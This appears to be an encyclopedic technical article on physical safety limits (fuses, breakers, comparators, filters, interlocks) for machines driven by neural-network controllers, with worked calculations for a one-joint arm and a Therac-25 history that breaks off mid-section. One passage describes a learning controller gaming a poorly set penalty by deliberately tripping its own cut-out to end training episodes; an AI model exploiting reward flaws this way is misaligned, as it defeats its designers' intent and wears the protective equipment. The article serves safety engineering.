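# Hardware interlocks, cut-outs and filters that limit what machine-learning systems can do

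## How a physical limit acts on a model's output

A physical limit is any device outside a machine-learning model's software that restricts what the model's output can do. Fuses, end stops, relief valves and door switches all count when a model controls the equipment. The model is the trained component itself and can be of any type, such as a small neural network that sets the current in a motor or a large language model that operates a laboratory instrument. Its output becomes a command when a program sends it to equipment, for instance as a requested motor current or valve position.

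Most of these devices predate machine-learning models. Chemical plants, railways and kitchen appliances already used them to limit the effects of mistakes by human operators and ordinary controllers. Engineers who now connect a neural network to a machine mostly use the same parts.

### From the model to the world

When a robot arm's model outputs a target angle for one joint, software converts the number into the right units and frame of reference and passes it to a controller. The controller compares the target with the measured angle, often hundreds of times a second, and computes a torque to close the gap. Drive electronics turn the torque command into a current, the motor turns the current into movement, and the arm pushes on whatever is in its way. Sensors measure the result, and the model produces its next output.

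Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots with learned control, give a common form of the controller's calculation:

u = K(a − q) + B(ȧ − q̇) + f

Here u is the torque, a the target angle, q the measured angle, and ȧ and q̇ their rates of change. K is the controller's stiffness, B is its damping, and f corrects for gravity, friction or contact loads. Suppose K is 200 newton-metres per radian, f is omitted, and the arm is at rest against an obstacle. A steady target 0.05 radians past the obstacle then produces a torque of 10 newton-metres, and one 0.5 radians past it produces 100. The arm may routinely reach both target angles without trouble, so a program that checks only whether the angle is in range will pass both and miss the danger, which first appears later, in the torque.

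Engineers can put a limit at any step of this chain. In the software, they can add a supervisor, a program that checks the model's commands or the state of the equipment and can override the model. They can install a gate or a hardware filter on the wires that leave the computer. They can also limit the current from the power supply, and a cut-out on the supply line can shut off the power entirely. At the joint, a slipping clutch caps the torque and a steel stop ends the arm's travel. Beyond the arm there may be a fence or, on other machines, a relief valve, which acts on the effect regardless of its cause.

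A limit near the end of the chain covers more faults than one near the start. The steel stop works whether the bad angle came from the model, a unit-conversion error or a failed transistor in the drive, whereas a supervisor sits upstream of the transistor and cannot correct its failure. But very little context is available that late in the chain. The stop acts at the same angle whether the arm is carrying a cup or reaching for someone's face.

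### Five kinds of limit

A limiter caps a quantity while operation continues. For example, a restrictor on an upstairs window stops it from opening more than a hand's width but still lets air into the room.

A hardware filter passes some components of a signal and weakens others. A car's springs and dampers do this mechanically, so the body rises with a hill but barely moves with the bumps of cobbles. The simplest electrical version is a resistor R and a capacitor C, which together scale a component of frequency f by 1/√(1 + (f/f₀)²), where f₀ = 1/(2πRC). If f₀ is 10 hertz, a command that oscillates once a second passes almost unchanged, and one that oscillates a hundred times a second is reduced to about a tenth of its size. A constant command passes at full size, however large it is, so a low-pass filter like this one softens sudden changes but does not correct a wrong value that persists.

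A cut-out disconnects power when a measured quantity passes a threshold. The circuit breaker in a household fuse box is the familiar case.

An interlock prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. Every microwave oven sold in the United States must have two independent interlocks on its door. According to *Microwave Ovens*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, the interlocks stop the oven from producing microwaves as soon as someone releases the latch or opens the door, and a separate monitor stops the oven if one or both interlocks fail.

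A gate is a digital hardware element that passes or blocks commands. Many laptops contain a very similar element that acts on sound instead of commands. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a sensor that detects when the lid is closed and signals a small block of logic that nobody can reprogram. Within half a second, the logic cuts either the microphone's data lines or an input it needs to run, such as its clock. Apple intends this to prevent any software, even with the highest operating system privileges, from turning the microphone back on while the lid is closed.

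Limiters and filters cap a model's output but let the machine keep working, even if it reaches the cap twenty times a day. A cap on strength doesn't limit duration, so a heater that a limiter holds to half power will still boil a tank dry if the model leaves it on all night. A cut-out trips, which means that it stops the work and moves the equipment to a safe state when some quantity passes a threshold. Designers often fit both, with the cap for everyday excess and the trip threshold set above the cap.

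Interlocks fit this division less neatly. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes them from trips in its guidance for major chemical sites. A trip responds once a process has begun to leave its safe range, while an interlock prevents an operator or control system from taking an action that would cause this. The microwave door does both, because opening it stops a running oven and the oven can't start until it is closed.

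### The parts of a trip

Every trip needs a sensor, a threshold, a decision element that compares them, and a final element that removes power or closes a valve. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a university text on protective systems, describes a trip for a tank under pressure. A pressure transmitter on the tank is the sensor. The threshold is a "high high" setting, above the "high" setting that only sounds an alarm. When the pressure exceeds this threshold, the decision element (process engineers call it a logic solver) switches off the signal to a small electrically operated valve, which changes position and causes the main shutdown valve to close. A fuse does the same job with a single strip of metal, which heats with the current, melts at a certain temperature and leaves a gap in the circuit.

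A trip can fail at any of its parts, including a sensor that measures the wrong quantity. HSE gives the example of a stirred chemical reactor, where stirring helps carry heat away and its loss can lead to a runaway reaction. If the stirrer's blades fall off, a shaft-speed sensor won't detect the loss because the shaft keeps turning at the right speed, but a torque sensor will. HSE generally advises measuring the dangerous quantity as directly as possible.

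The threshold has to allow for the time that everything else takes. LANL's *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (2014), a standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, gives the example of a system that must act within 30 seconds. It allots less than 10 seconds to the sensor and logic and less than 15 to the valve. Suppose the pressure in Lundteigen's tank can climb by 0.1 bar a second. In 25 seconds it gains 2.5 bar, so the threshold must lie at least that far below the pressure that the tank can bear:

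threshold ≤ highest tolerable value − (fastest rise × response time)

If the engineer sets the trip threshold too low, ordinary fluctuations cause spurious trips, which stop the machine when there is no danger. An upstream limiter or filter can help by slowing the fastest change the model can command. The trip then needs a smaller margin below the dangerous level, so the threshold can be set higher.

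HSE notes that final elements are often the least reliable part of the arrangement. Valves stick and switches wear. Many modern motor drives also contain programmable parts that can fail in ways engineers cannot readily predict. HSE says it is normally practicable for the trip signal to act directly on the final contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the motor, so that the trip does not depend on the drive's program.

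### Safe state, latching and fail-safe design

The safe state is the condition a trip puts the equipment in. For a lathe or a heater, this is usually power off. Lundteigen lists exceptions. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. Even for machines that can stop, cutting the power may not be enough. The EU's rules for lifting machinery, published on EUR-Lex, require that a load cannot fall freely when the power supply fails. In practice, this takes a brake or another way to hold the load.

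Once a machine has tripped, it should normally stay tripped until a person resets it, which engineers call latching. The measured quantity often returns to normal as soon as the power goes off. Without a latch, the machine would then restart by itself, perhaps while someone is reaching inside, receive the same bad command from the same model, and trip again, perhaps many times a minute. Under HSE's guidance, a trip that resets itself needs adequate justification. Interlocks, by contrast, normally reset themselves when their condition is met again, as when someone closes an oven door.

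Fail-safe design deals with faults in the protection itself. The standard arrangement for a motor uses a contactor, in which a spring pulls the contacts open and an electromagnet holds them closed. The magnet's current runs in one loop through the emergency-stop button, the trip relay's contacts and any other protective switches. If any of these opens the loop, the magnet loses its current and the spring opens the contactor, which stops the motor. A broken wire, a loose plug or a failed control supply also cuts the current, so these faults stop the motor too.

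In the opposite design, the trip has to send a current to push the contacts apart. If a wire breaks, the machine runs normally for months, and nobody notices the fault until the next demand, the moment when the protection has to act to prevent harm. With the loop, a broken wire stops the machine, so the fault is noticed at once. Foord and Howard (2008), in *Energise or De-Energise to Trip?*, call "de-energise to trip" a long-established principle and trace it to the danger of common-cause failures, in which one event, most obviously a loss of electrical power, disables several protective devices together.

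The same principle applies to spring-loaded valves that close when the air or electricity supply fails, and to sensor signals. Many industrial sensors report on a scale from 4 to 20 milliamperes, so a reading of zero milliamperes indicates a fault rather than a low value.

LANL warns that a fail-safe design does not guarantee that all possible failures lead to the safe state. If the contactor's contacts weld together, they stay closed even with no current in the magnet. The FDA once investigated a microwave oven in which a single loose connector had touched the terminal next to it and welded itself there, which bypassed every door interlock and let the oven run with its door open. Lundteigen notes that fail-safe wiring also causes more spurious trips, because otherwise harmless faults stop the machine. It also helps little where safety requires something to keep running. Emergency cooling,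 for example, needs powered pumps, so designers have to rely on reserve power supplies.

### From steel stops to supervisors

Engineers often call all of this "hardware", so a "hardware interlock" on a factory robot may well be a computer running a program. STFC's *Interlocks for Personnel and Environmental Protection*, a safety code from the British research council that runs large laser and accelerator facilities, puts mechanical, electrical and electronic systems under one heading. Apple describes the microphone cut-off as a hardware disconnect on every Mac laptop with Apple processors or the T2 security chip, but says it works "in hardware alone" on a somewhat shorter list of models.

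Physical limits fall on a scale, and those at one end consist only of physical parts, such as a steel stop, a fuse or a motor too weak to do damage. STFC makes wide use of purely mechanical trapped-key systems, which ensure that a hazard is gone before anyone enters the area. In a simple version, the same key opens the door and keeps the machine switched on, and it cannot be in both locks at once.

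Hardwired relays and analogue circuits come next, and they combine a few signals in a fixed way. Four relay contacts have sixteen possible combinations, and a technician can try all of them in an afternoon. Programmable safety controllers are further along. These are industrial computers, often certified by an outside body, and they can do things that are awkward with relays, such as changing a speed limit according to what the machine is doing. They also run software, which can contain a design mistake that sound wiring will not reveal. The supervisor is at the far end, and may be an ordinary program on the same computer as the model.

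Protection further along this scale can take more into account, but it also has more that can go wrong. HSE says it prefers simple technology to complex technology. It is at least as important that the protection is independent, so that a fault in the model or its software cannot also disable it. For full independence, Lundteigen requires a protective system to have its own sensors, logic and final elements. A supervisor rarely meets that standard. Gao and colleagues point out that a failure in shared memory, power, scheduling or estimates of the robot's position can disable a learned controller and its safeguards together. A relay can also fall short if it relies on the model's own sensor.

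Engineers would need physical limits less if they could verify the model itself, but they mostly cannot. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives three reasons. Engineers cannot rely on a learned model for inputs unlike its training data, current methods are poor at recognising such inputs, and large networks are too hard to understand for an inspector to find the gaps. The report contrasts a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards allow for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, since the first figure counts errors per picture and the second is normally a rate per hour, but the difference is too large to be explained by the units. HSE, in guidance written mainly for older expert systems, already treats a learning system in direct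 control of a process as "novel" and asks for a specific assessment of the risks.

An engineer can test a relay or a steel stop without reference to the model, which is a great advantage. This independence is also the source of the device's main weakness, because it cannot distinguish a right action from a wrong one of the same size. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can obey its force and speed limits and still carry a cup to a destination that an attacker chose. A software check might catch that, if it does not share the model's sensors or its mistakes. Whether the physical limit or the software check makes the whole system safer depends largely on whether the danger shows up in a quantity that a simple device can measure, and on whether the machine can safely stop when it does.

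## A current cut-out on a motor driven by a neural network

Motor current is easy to measure, and both the force a machine exerts and the heat in its windings, which can be dangerous, depend directly on it. This section uses a small example design, with invented but realistic numbers, to calculate how much a current limit protects against each danger.

A robot arm 0.4 metres long has a single joint and swings in a horizontal plane, so the motor does not have to hold it against gravity. A neural network reads the arm's angle and speed and outputs a current, which an electronic drive with a 36-volt supply sends through the motor. Normal work takes up to 10 amperes (A), but the drive can supply 60 A because its manufacturer built it for larger motors. Each ampere produces 0.5 newton-metres of torque, and the motor's winding resistance is 0.5 ohm.

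In *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning, Zhang and Deng (2026) report that nearly all learned controllers output a position rather than a current, typically 5 to 50 times a second, and that faster servo loops turn this into motor current. A target position beyond an obstacle therefore produces a high current, so a cut-out on the motor works the same way as it does with a controller that sets the current directly.

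### From amperes to newtons

The force at the tip is the torque divided by the length of the arm, and the heat in the winding is the square of the current times the resistance:

F = 0.5 × I / 0.4  P = I² × 0.5

At 10 A the arm pushes with 12.5 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a large bottle of water, and the winding gives off 50 watts of heat. At 60 A the force is six times as great, at 75 N, but the heat is 36 times as great, at 1,800 watts, about as much as an electric kettle gives off.

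A cut-out that disconnects the motor above 15 A limits the arm's push in steady operation to 0.5 × 15 / 0.4 = 18.75 N. This limit depends only on two properties of the machine and the cut-out's setting, so retraining the network doesn't change it.

However, the force is limited to 18.75 N only at the tip. The cut-out limits the torque to 7.5 newton-metres, and that torque produces a larger force closer to the joint. A finger caught 10 centimetres from the axis would feel 75 N, as much as the tip exerts at 60 A.

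The bound also leaves out momentum. Suppose the arm weighs a little under a kilogram, which gives it a moment of inertia of about 0.05 kg·m². If the network applies 14 A while the arm swings freely through half a radian (29 degrees), the motor puts 3.5 joules into it and the tip reaches 4.7 metres a second without the cut-out tripping. If a hard object then stops the tip within a centimetre, the average force is 350 N.

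In a real arm, friction and weight also affect the motor current. Zhang and Deng note that the high-ratio gearboxes of conventional industrial arms make motor current a poor estimate of outside force. *NeoWorld-3* (2026) estimates fingertip force from motor current on arms without force sensors, but only after each arm has been moved through ten poses to fit its friction and the gain of its motors. The software then subtracts the predicted friction and gravity from every reading. A plain cut-out doesn't make this correction. If overcoming friction in the gearbox takes 3 A, the cut-out trips at a lower outside force than the designer calculated, which is harmless. But on an arm that moves up and down, the arm's own weight presses on whatever is underneath even when the motor draws no current.

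The cut-out's position also matters, because the current from the supply differs from the current in the motor. The drive switches its 36 volts on and off thousands of times a second to give the motor a lower average voltage. While the arm is stationary, 15 A through the winding takes only 7.5 volts, or 112.5 watts, which the supply can deliver with about 3 A. A 15 A cut-out in the supply line would therefore pass up to 540 watts. Ignoring losses in the drive, that could push 33 A through the stationary motor, and the arm would press with 41 N instead of 18.75 N. In the rest of the example, the cut-out is in the motor's own lead.

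### Fuse, breaker and comparator

How fast a fuse melts depends on the square of the current. According to the *Fuseology Design Guide* from Littelfuse, a large fuse manufacturer, the energy needed to melt the metal strip corresponds to a fixed value of I²t, where I is the current and t is the time. Laboratories measure this value with pulses so strong that the strip melts within about 8 milliseconds, before heat can escape. After the strip melts, an arc carries the current across the gap a little longer.

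Littelfuse advises loading a fuse to no more than 75 percent of its rating. A motor that draws 10 A therefore needs a fuse rated for at least 13.3 A, and the designer would probably pick a 15 A one. A fuse must carry its rated current and opens only at a higher one. Under the North American standard, it must open within an hour at 135 percent of its rating and within two minutes at 200 percent. The arm could therefore press with 25 N for up to an hour, or with 37.5 N for up to two minutes, even if the fuse meets the standard.

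At 60 A the fuse is faster. If its melting I²t is 300 A²s, it needs at least 300 / 60² = 0.083 seconds to melt, and in practice longer, because some heat escapes. International tests of miniature fuses at ten times the rating allow 0.02 seconds for a quick-acting type and 0.15 seconds for a time-lag type, but this drive can't supply ten times 15 A, so the fuse will never work in the range where it is fastest.

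The fuse also lets short pulses through. A 60 A pulse that lasts 0.03 seconds amounts to 108 A²s, or 36 percent of the melting value. According to a chart in the guide, a fuse withstands about 1,000 pulses of 38 percent if it has ten seconds to cool between them, so the network could deliver about that many before metal fatigue opened the fuse. The engineer might well then blame what Littelfuse calls nuisance opening and fit a bigger fuse. That can be a mistake, since fuses that keep blowing are sometimes the first sign of a software fault, as they were on the Therac-20 radiotherapy machine.

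A thermal-magnetic circuit breaker combines a slow detector with a fast one. Machine Design's *Thermal-magnetic circuit breakers* (2006) describes the slow detector as a strip of two metals in the path of the current. An overload heats the strip, which bends until it pushes a trip bar and opens the circuit. The fast detector is an electromagnet, which trips the breaker once the current is strong enough. Phoenix Contact's *Overview of the thermal-magnetic circuit breaker product ranges (CB TM1, UT 6)* gives a trip time of 3 to 5 milliseconds for a short circuit.

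Whether 60 A trips the breaker at once depends on its type, which is a letter in the product code. Weinmann's *What you need to know about miniature circuit breaker trip curves*, a technical article from the manufacturer ABB, lists the ranges in which the electromagnet acts. A type Z breaker trips at 2 to 3 times its rating, type B at 3 to 5 times, type C at 5 to 10, type K at 10 to 14 and type D at 10 to 20. Since 60 A is four times the rating of a 15 A breaker, type Z trips at once, type B may or may not, and the others trip only through the bending strip. Some breakers need even more current. The electromagnet in a 15 A model described in Schneider Electric's *Thermal-Magnetic Protection for Circuit Breakers* does not act on alternating currents up to 400 A and trips by 600 A. Such a breaker protects the wiring from a short circuit but does almost nothing to limit the arm's force.

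The third option measures the current electronically. The engineer puts a shunt, a resistor with very low resistance, in the motor lead. A current of 15 A through a 0.005 ohm shunt produces 75 millivolts. A comparator, a circuit that compares two voltages, checks this against a fixed reference. The chip in Texas Instruments' *INA300-Q1* (2015) does this, with one external resistor setting the threshold. It can raise an alert within 10 microseconds and latch it. Because the network can drive the arm in both directions, the design needs two comparators, one for each direction of the current. Either alert opens the loop that holds the contactor closed.

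The contactor takes far longer to respond than the chip. *ETC2 H-A4A Contactor 60 amp Datasheet* allows up to 25 milliseconds for the contacts to open, which is 2,500 times the comparator's fastest response. When the current in the contactor's coil stops, the coil produces a voltage spike that can damage nearby electronics, so electricians often add a diode to absorb it. Siemens' *Contactor Overvoltage Damping* says that a plain diode lengthens the opening delay by a factor of 6 to 9, which would turn 25 milliseconds into 150 or more. Used instead of the diode, a resistor and capacitor in series add less than 1 millisecond, and a voltage-dependent resistor adds 2 to 5.

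The diode can also stop the contacts from opening at all. TE Connectivity, a maker of relays, explains that the contacts need to separate quickly to break the light welds that form when they close on a heavy current. A diode makes the magnetic field decay slowly, so the moving part loses speed and may briefly reverse. The company attributes many random welds to the diode. It recommends combining the diode with a Zener diode, which allows a higher voltage and drains the coil's energy faster.

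A current of 60 A for 25 milliseconds puts only 45 joules of heat into the winding. But if nothing is in the way, it accelerates the tip of the arm to about 6 metres a second, over a distance of 7 or 8 centimetres. When the contacts open, the arm keeps moving, because a cut-out removes power but doesn't brake. A designer can also connect the comparator to the drive's transistors, which switch off in microseconds, and keep the contactor in case a transistor fails and conducts permanently.

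On some machines, cutting the current is dangerous. *Generalizing deep reinforcement learning across cable-driven parallel robot configurations with actuator-level policies* (2026) deals with a robot that hangs from motor-driven cables. If a motor's current drops too low, its cable goes slack and may tangle, so the researchers also set a minimum current. A cut-out like the arm's would make the cable go slack.

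### The inverse-time formula

Many protective relays deliberately wait, and wait longer for a small overload than for a large one. The standard for them is IEC's *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2009), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. For the curve called standard inverse, the time to trip is

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the current, Is the threshold, and TMS the time multiplier setting, which the engineer adjusts to shorten or lengthen all the trip times on the curve. Schneider Electric's *Normal Inverse Overcurrent* offers the same curve in a relay for motors.

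A current of 60 A is four times the 15 A threshold, Is. Since 4^0.02 is 1.0281, the fraction is 0.14 / 0.0281, or 4.98 seconds. With a TMS of 0.1, the relay trips after 0.498 seconds. The other times below are values from Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables*, multiplied by 0.1.

| Motor current | Force at the tip | Heat in the winding | Time to trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 A | 20.6 N | 136 W | 7.3 s |
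| 30 A | 37.5 N | 450 W | 1.0 s |
| 45 A | 56.3 N | 1,013 W | 0.63 s |
| 60 A | 75 N | 1,800 W | 0.50 s |

The relay's half-second delay is easily short enough to keep the motor from overheating. In that time at 60 A, the winding absorbs about 900 joules, which warms half a kilogram of copper by less than 5 °C. A full minute would heat it by more than 500 °C if no heat escaped. But if a person's hand is caught between the arm and a table, the arm presses on it with 75 N for that half second, so the relay acts too late to prevent the injury.

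A different curve would not help much. IEC relays also have "very inverse" and "extremely inverse" curves, which are much faster at high multiples of the threshold, but at four times the threshold all three curves take between 4.5 and 5.4 seconds for a TMS of 1. GE's *P642* relay manual notes that the standard curve still has a significant operating time at high fault currents. That curve's exponent is so small that even at ten times the threshold the time only falls to 3 seconds. To catch a collision, the designer has to add an instantaneous element, which IEC defines as one with no intentional delay.

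The formula assumes a constant current. For a changing one, the standard requires the relay to add up fractions of the trip time, so that it trips when

∫ dt / t(I) = 1

Suppose the network commands 60 A under this rule and nothing is in the arm's way. A turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so the current falls as the arm speeds up. Without friction, it drops back below 15 A after about 0.16 seconds, by which time the arm has swung most of the way round. The relay never trips, because the sum is still less than a third.

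Bursts cause a similar problem. If the network alternates between 0.4 seconds at 60 A and 0.1 seconds at zero, each burst brings the sum to 0.8. The IEC standard allows a relay to reset to zero immediately when the current falls below the threshold. Such a relay would never trip on this pattern, though the winding would give off an average of 1,440 watts. The standard also describes relays that hold the sum for a set time or reduce it gradually, and these would trip during the second burst. Power line operators have long dealt with intermittent faults, and a network that has learned to switch quickly between extremes can produce the same pattern in a motor. The reset setting therefore deserves as much attention as the threshold.

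Finally, the relay may not trip exactly at its setting. A manufacturer may guarantee operation only from 1.3 times the setting, and the timing has to be accurate only from twice the setting. With a setting of 15 A, the guaranteed bound could therefore be 19.5 A, which corresponds to a force of 24.4 N.

### Capping the current instead

A current-limited supply is clearly better at limiting force than all these devices, which let the 60 A flow before they react. If the network commands 60 A, the motor gets only 15 A, and the arm presses with 18.75 N and never harder, even for 25 milliseconds.

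Engineers can buy a current cut-out as a chip called an eFuse. *Basics of eFuses* (Panguloori, 2016) presents it as a way to hold currents and voltages to safe levels during a fault. Texas Instruments gives the example of a load that would draw 4 A through an eFuse with a limit of 3 A. The chip holds the current at about 3 A until the overload ends or the chip reaches roughly 150 °C. If it gets that hot, it shuts off, then either stays off or restarts automatically, depending on the model.

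A limiter of this kind gets hot because it absorbs the voltage the load does not use. If it fed the stationary arm motor straight from 36 volts, the motor would take 7.5 volts at 15 A, and the limiter would absorb the other 28.5 volts, turning 428 watts into heat. Larger drives avoid this by switching on and off quickly, and the limit then depends on the circuit that controls the switching.

The simplest way to limit the current in this arm is to use a lower-voltage supply. At 7.5 volts, no more than 15 A can flow through 0.5 ohm while the motor is stationary, whatever the network commands and whatever fails in the drive. However, the lower voltage also limits the arm's speed. With 10 A flowing, the tip would reach only 2 metres a second, because at that speed the motor generates 2.5 volts against the supply, leaving 5 volts to drive the current. If the network then suddenly commands the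 opposite direction, the motor's 2.5 volts add to the supply voltage and drive 20 A for a moment.

The cap limits the motor's force but does not keep the winding from overheating. The network can hold the current at 15 A indefinitely, and the winding then gives off 112.5 watts. If the winding warms by 1.5 °C for each watt, it reaches 75 °C above its surroundings in normal work and 169 °C above them at the cap, which is too hot for many kinds of insulation. The slow relay can limit this heating. Set to 11 A with a TMS of 1, it would not trip during normal work but would trip after about 22 seconds at the cap.

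Research robots often limit motor current in software. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that learns to play video games by moving a real joystick. When one of its motors failed to reach its target quickly, the current rose so high that someone had to restart the motor. The team added a "high-current reflex", a program that checks the current at a high rate. If the current exceeds a threshold, the program sets the motor's target to its present position and switches off the torque for one millisecond. The robots then ran for weeks without significant wear. On the arms in *NeoWorld-3*, software checks the motor current and several other quantities 100 times a second and can hold the arm where it is. Both programs are supervisors, which cost nothing extra and can respond more gently than a contactor but lack its independence.

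### Filtering the command

A voltage command can do damage even when it is within the permitted range. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, trained a neural network in simulation to swing up a pendulum on a motor-driven cart. The network set the motor's voltage within the manufacturer's specified range of −10 to +10 volts. In the laboratory, the cart broke a plastic wheel within about two seconds. In one instance, the voltage went from −6.5 to +9.1 volts in a fiftieth of a second, and the wheel slipped as the cart changed direction.

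From the constants they list, 10 volts drives just under 4 A through the stationary motor and pushes the cart with about 17 N. A cut-out set above that would have had little to respond to. Xu and Tran explain that training for the highest reward tends to produce "bang-bang" control, which jumps between the extremes, and that nothing in the training accounted for the limits of the real motor. Their remedy was a first-order low-pass filter:

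τẏ + y = x

Here x is the raw command, y is the filtered command, and τ is the time constant, set to 0.3 seconds. With commands between −10 and +10 volts, the filtered voltage can't change faster than 20 / 0.3, or about 67 volts a second. The two jumps recorded before the filter was added both exceeded 750 volts a second.

In the arm, the designer can build the same filter from a 10-kilohm resistor and a 3.2-microfarad capacitor on the wire that carries the command to the drive. The time constant is then 0.032 seconds and the cut-off frequency is 5 hertz. The filter reduces a 50-hertz oscillation to 1/√(1 + 10²), or about a tenth, of its size. If the network's command swings between +10 and −10 A at 50 hertz, the arm receives about 1 A in each direction, while a movement that repeats once a second keeps 98 percent of its strength.

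The filter only delays the rise in current when the command stays at 60 A. If the motor is carrying 10 A when the bad command arrives, the filtered current passes 15 A after 3 milliseconds. The delay still helps the contactor, because when its contacts open 25 milliseconds later, the current has reached about 40 A instead of 60. A limit on the rate of change has a similar effect. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), the robot arm's software caps each joint's torque and limits how fast that torque can change to 990 newton-metres a second.

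The cost of a filter is delay, and delay can make a stable arm unstable. Suppose the network has learned to act like a spring and damper, with torque K(a − q) − Bq̇, where a is the target angle and q the actual one. As the arm swings towards the target, the spring's pull should ease off. The filter makes the arm feel the pull from about τ seconds earlier, when it was stronger, so the arm gets a little extra push in the direction it is already moving. This cancels part of the damping. With the filter in place, the equation of motion becomes

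Jτq⃛ + Jq̈ + Bq̇ + Kq = Ka

where J is the arm's moment of inertia. The standard stability test for such an equation, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, shows that oscillations die out only if B > τK.

With K = 50 newton-metres per radian and B = 1.25 newton-metre-seconds per radian, the arm overshoots by about a quarter without the filter and then settles. If an engineer adds the filter to protect the gears, τK is 1.6, which is more than B, so the arm swings about five times a second and the swings double in size roughly every 0.4 seconds. An oscillation that starts at 1 A passes 15 A in less than two seconds and trips the cut-out.

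The designer can raise the cut-off to 10 hertz, which makes the arm stable again but lets through a fifth of the 50-hertz oscillation instead of a tenth. It is usually better to train the network with the filter in place, as Xu and Tran did, so that it learns to allow for the delay. Changing the filter after training means the network has to control a machine it did not train on. The filter was only part of Xu and Tran's solution. They also varied the simulated motor's properties during training, and only one of the controllers they tried in the laboratory succeeded.

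Filters of this kind are common on learned controllers. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) trained a network to balance a skid-steer loader and found that it could run without a filter, but that adding one could improve its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) put a 4-hertz filter on the output of a network that controls a two-legged robot. The paper warns that the whole robot may still oscillate, since the filter smooths only the command, and the training also kept a reward for smooth motion.

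### Choosing the threshold

The threshold must be above every current that normal work requires and below any that does harm. Starting currents usually make this difficult. Weinmann describes the choice between a sensitive breaker, which protects equipment well but often trips when motors and transformers start, and a less sensitive one, which keeps the process running but lets cables and loads get hotter.

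A current threshold that suits the arm with an empty gripper can be too low when the arm carries a load. With an empty gripper, a brisk start at 100 radians per second squared takes 5 newton-metres, or 10 A. A half-kilogram object at the tip raises the moment of inertia from 0.05 to 0.13 kg·m², and the same start takes 26 A. If the designer measured the currents with an empty gripper and chose a threshold of 15 A, every brisk start with this load causes a spurious trip. Raising the threshold to 30 A prevents these trips but doubles the permitted force to 37.5 N. The designer could instead let the current exceed 15 A for a twentieth of a second, but this covers only part of the start and also allows the higher current during the first part of a collision. The designer could also make the arm start more slowly when loaded. This keeps the lower force limit and is probably worth the lost time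 in most cases.

Sometimes no threshold can both allow normal work and prevent harm. Suppose the arm handles fragile objects and must never press with more than 15 N, which corresponds to 12 A. A relay that is only guaranteed to operate at 1.3 times its setting would have to be set to 9.2 A or less, which is below the 10 A that normal work draws. A comparator with an error of a few percent could be set between 10 A and 12 A. If normal work needed 14 A, even a perfect cut-out could not allow the work and enforce the limit, and the designer would have to change the arm or the task.

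A network that learns on the real machine can learn to cause trips. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) describes simulated motors that, like real ones, stop when the current or another quantity passes its limit, which ends the training episode. If the network receives negative rewards for as long as it runs, and the penalty for a stop is too small, its best strategy is to exceed the limit and end the episode early. The toolbox can therefore apply a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the training discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99 the penalty is 100, equal to the discounted total of losing one point at every step forever. On a real arm, a mistake in the reward could produce a network that repeatedly trips its own cut-out, wearing out the contacts even though the cut-out works correctly each time.

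### Fourteen amperes in the wrong place

Suppose a well-designed system has a 15 A cap, a slow relay to prevent overheating and a filter that the network has trained with. If the network commands 14 A, the arm can press with 17.5 N. Neither the cap nor the filter prevents this, though the relay may trip after about half a minute.

The force the arm can apply without tripping the cut-out is acceptable for pressing a lid onto a box, but it is also more than enough to push a glass flask off a bench or hold down a switch that should stay up. The current is the same in each case because it depends on how hard the motor works, not on where the arm is. A lower threshold would not separate the cases either, since pushing the flask may take less force than closing the lid.

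What the gripper holds matters just as much. A force of 17.5 N spread over a rubber pad of one square centimetre produces a pressure of 175 kilopascals, about that of a firm thumb. The same force on the point of a tool with an area of a tenth of a square millimetre produces a thousand times that pressure and will pierce skin. Injury limits for people therefore have to account for the shape of the contact. An end stop could keep the arm away from the shelf with the flasks, but it is impossible to tell from the motor's current whether the gripper is holding a sponge or a scalpel.

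## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which lost its hardware interlocks

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults but injured nobody, and it had protective hardware that the Therac-25 lacked. This comparison is close to a natural experiment on hardware and software protection, and engineers rarely get a closer one. Neither machine used machine learning. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software in assembly language over several years, for a small PDP-11 computer. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

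### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerates electrons and has two treatment modes. In electron mode, used for tumours near the surface, it sends the electrons straight into the patient, and magnets sweep the narrow beam across the treatment area to spread it to a safe strength. In X-ray mode, used for deeper tumours, it fires the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter evens out the X-ray beam but absorbs much of it, so a useful dose requires an electron current about 100 times as strong as in electron mode.

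A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. One position holds the sweeping magnets and another holds the target and filter. The third, the field-light position, holds a mirror and a lamp that show the operator where the beam will land, and the accelerator should stay off while the mirror is in place. If the strong X-ray current comes on when the target and filter are not in the beam's path, nothing properly weakens the beam before it reaches the patient.

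Hospitals then measured absorbed dose in rads, and a single treatment typically delivers about 200. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of people exposed to it. Later estimates of the doses that most of the six patients received range from 8,000 to 25,000 rads, though over small areas.

### What the manufacturer left out

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built two earlier machines with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, so there was no second mode to mix up with the first, while the Therac-20 produced both X-rays and electron beams. Both were older CGR machines with a computer added for convenience. They could run without the computer and kept the industry's standard interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the sweeping of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks checked other parts of the machine.

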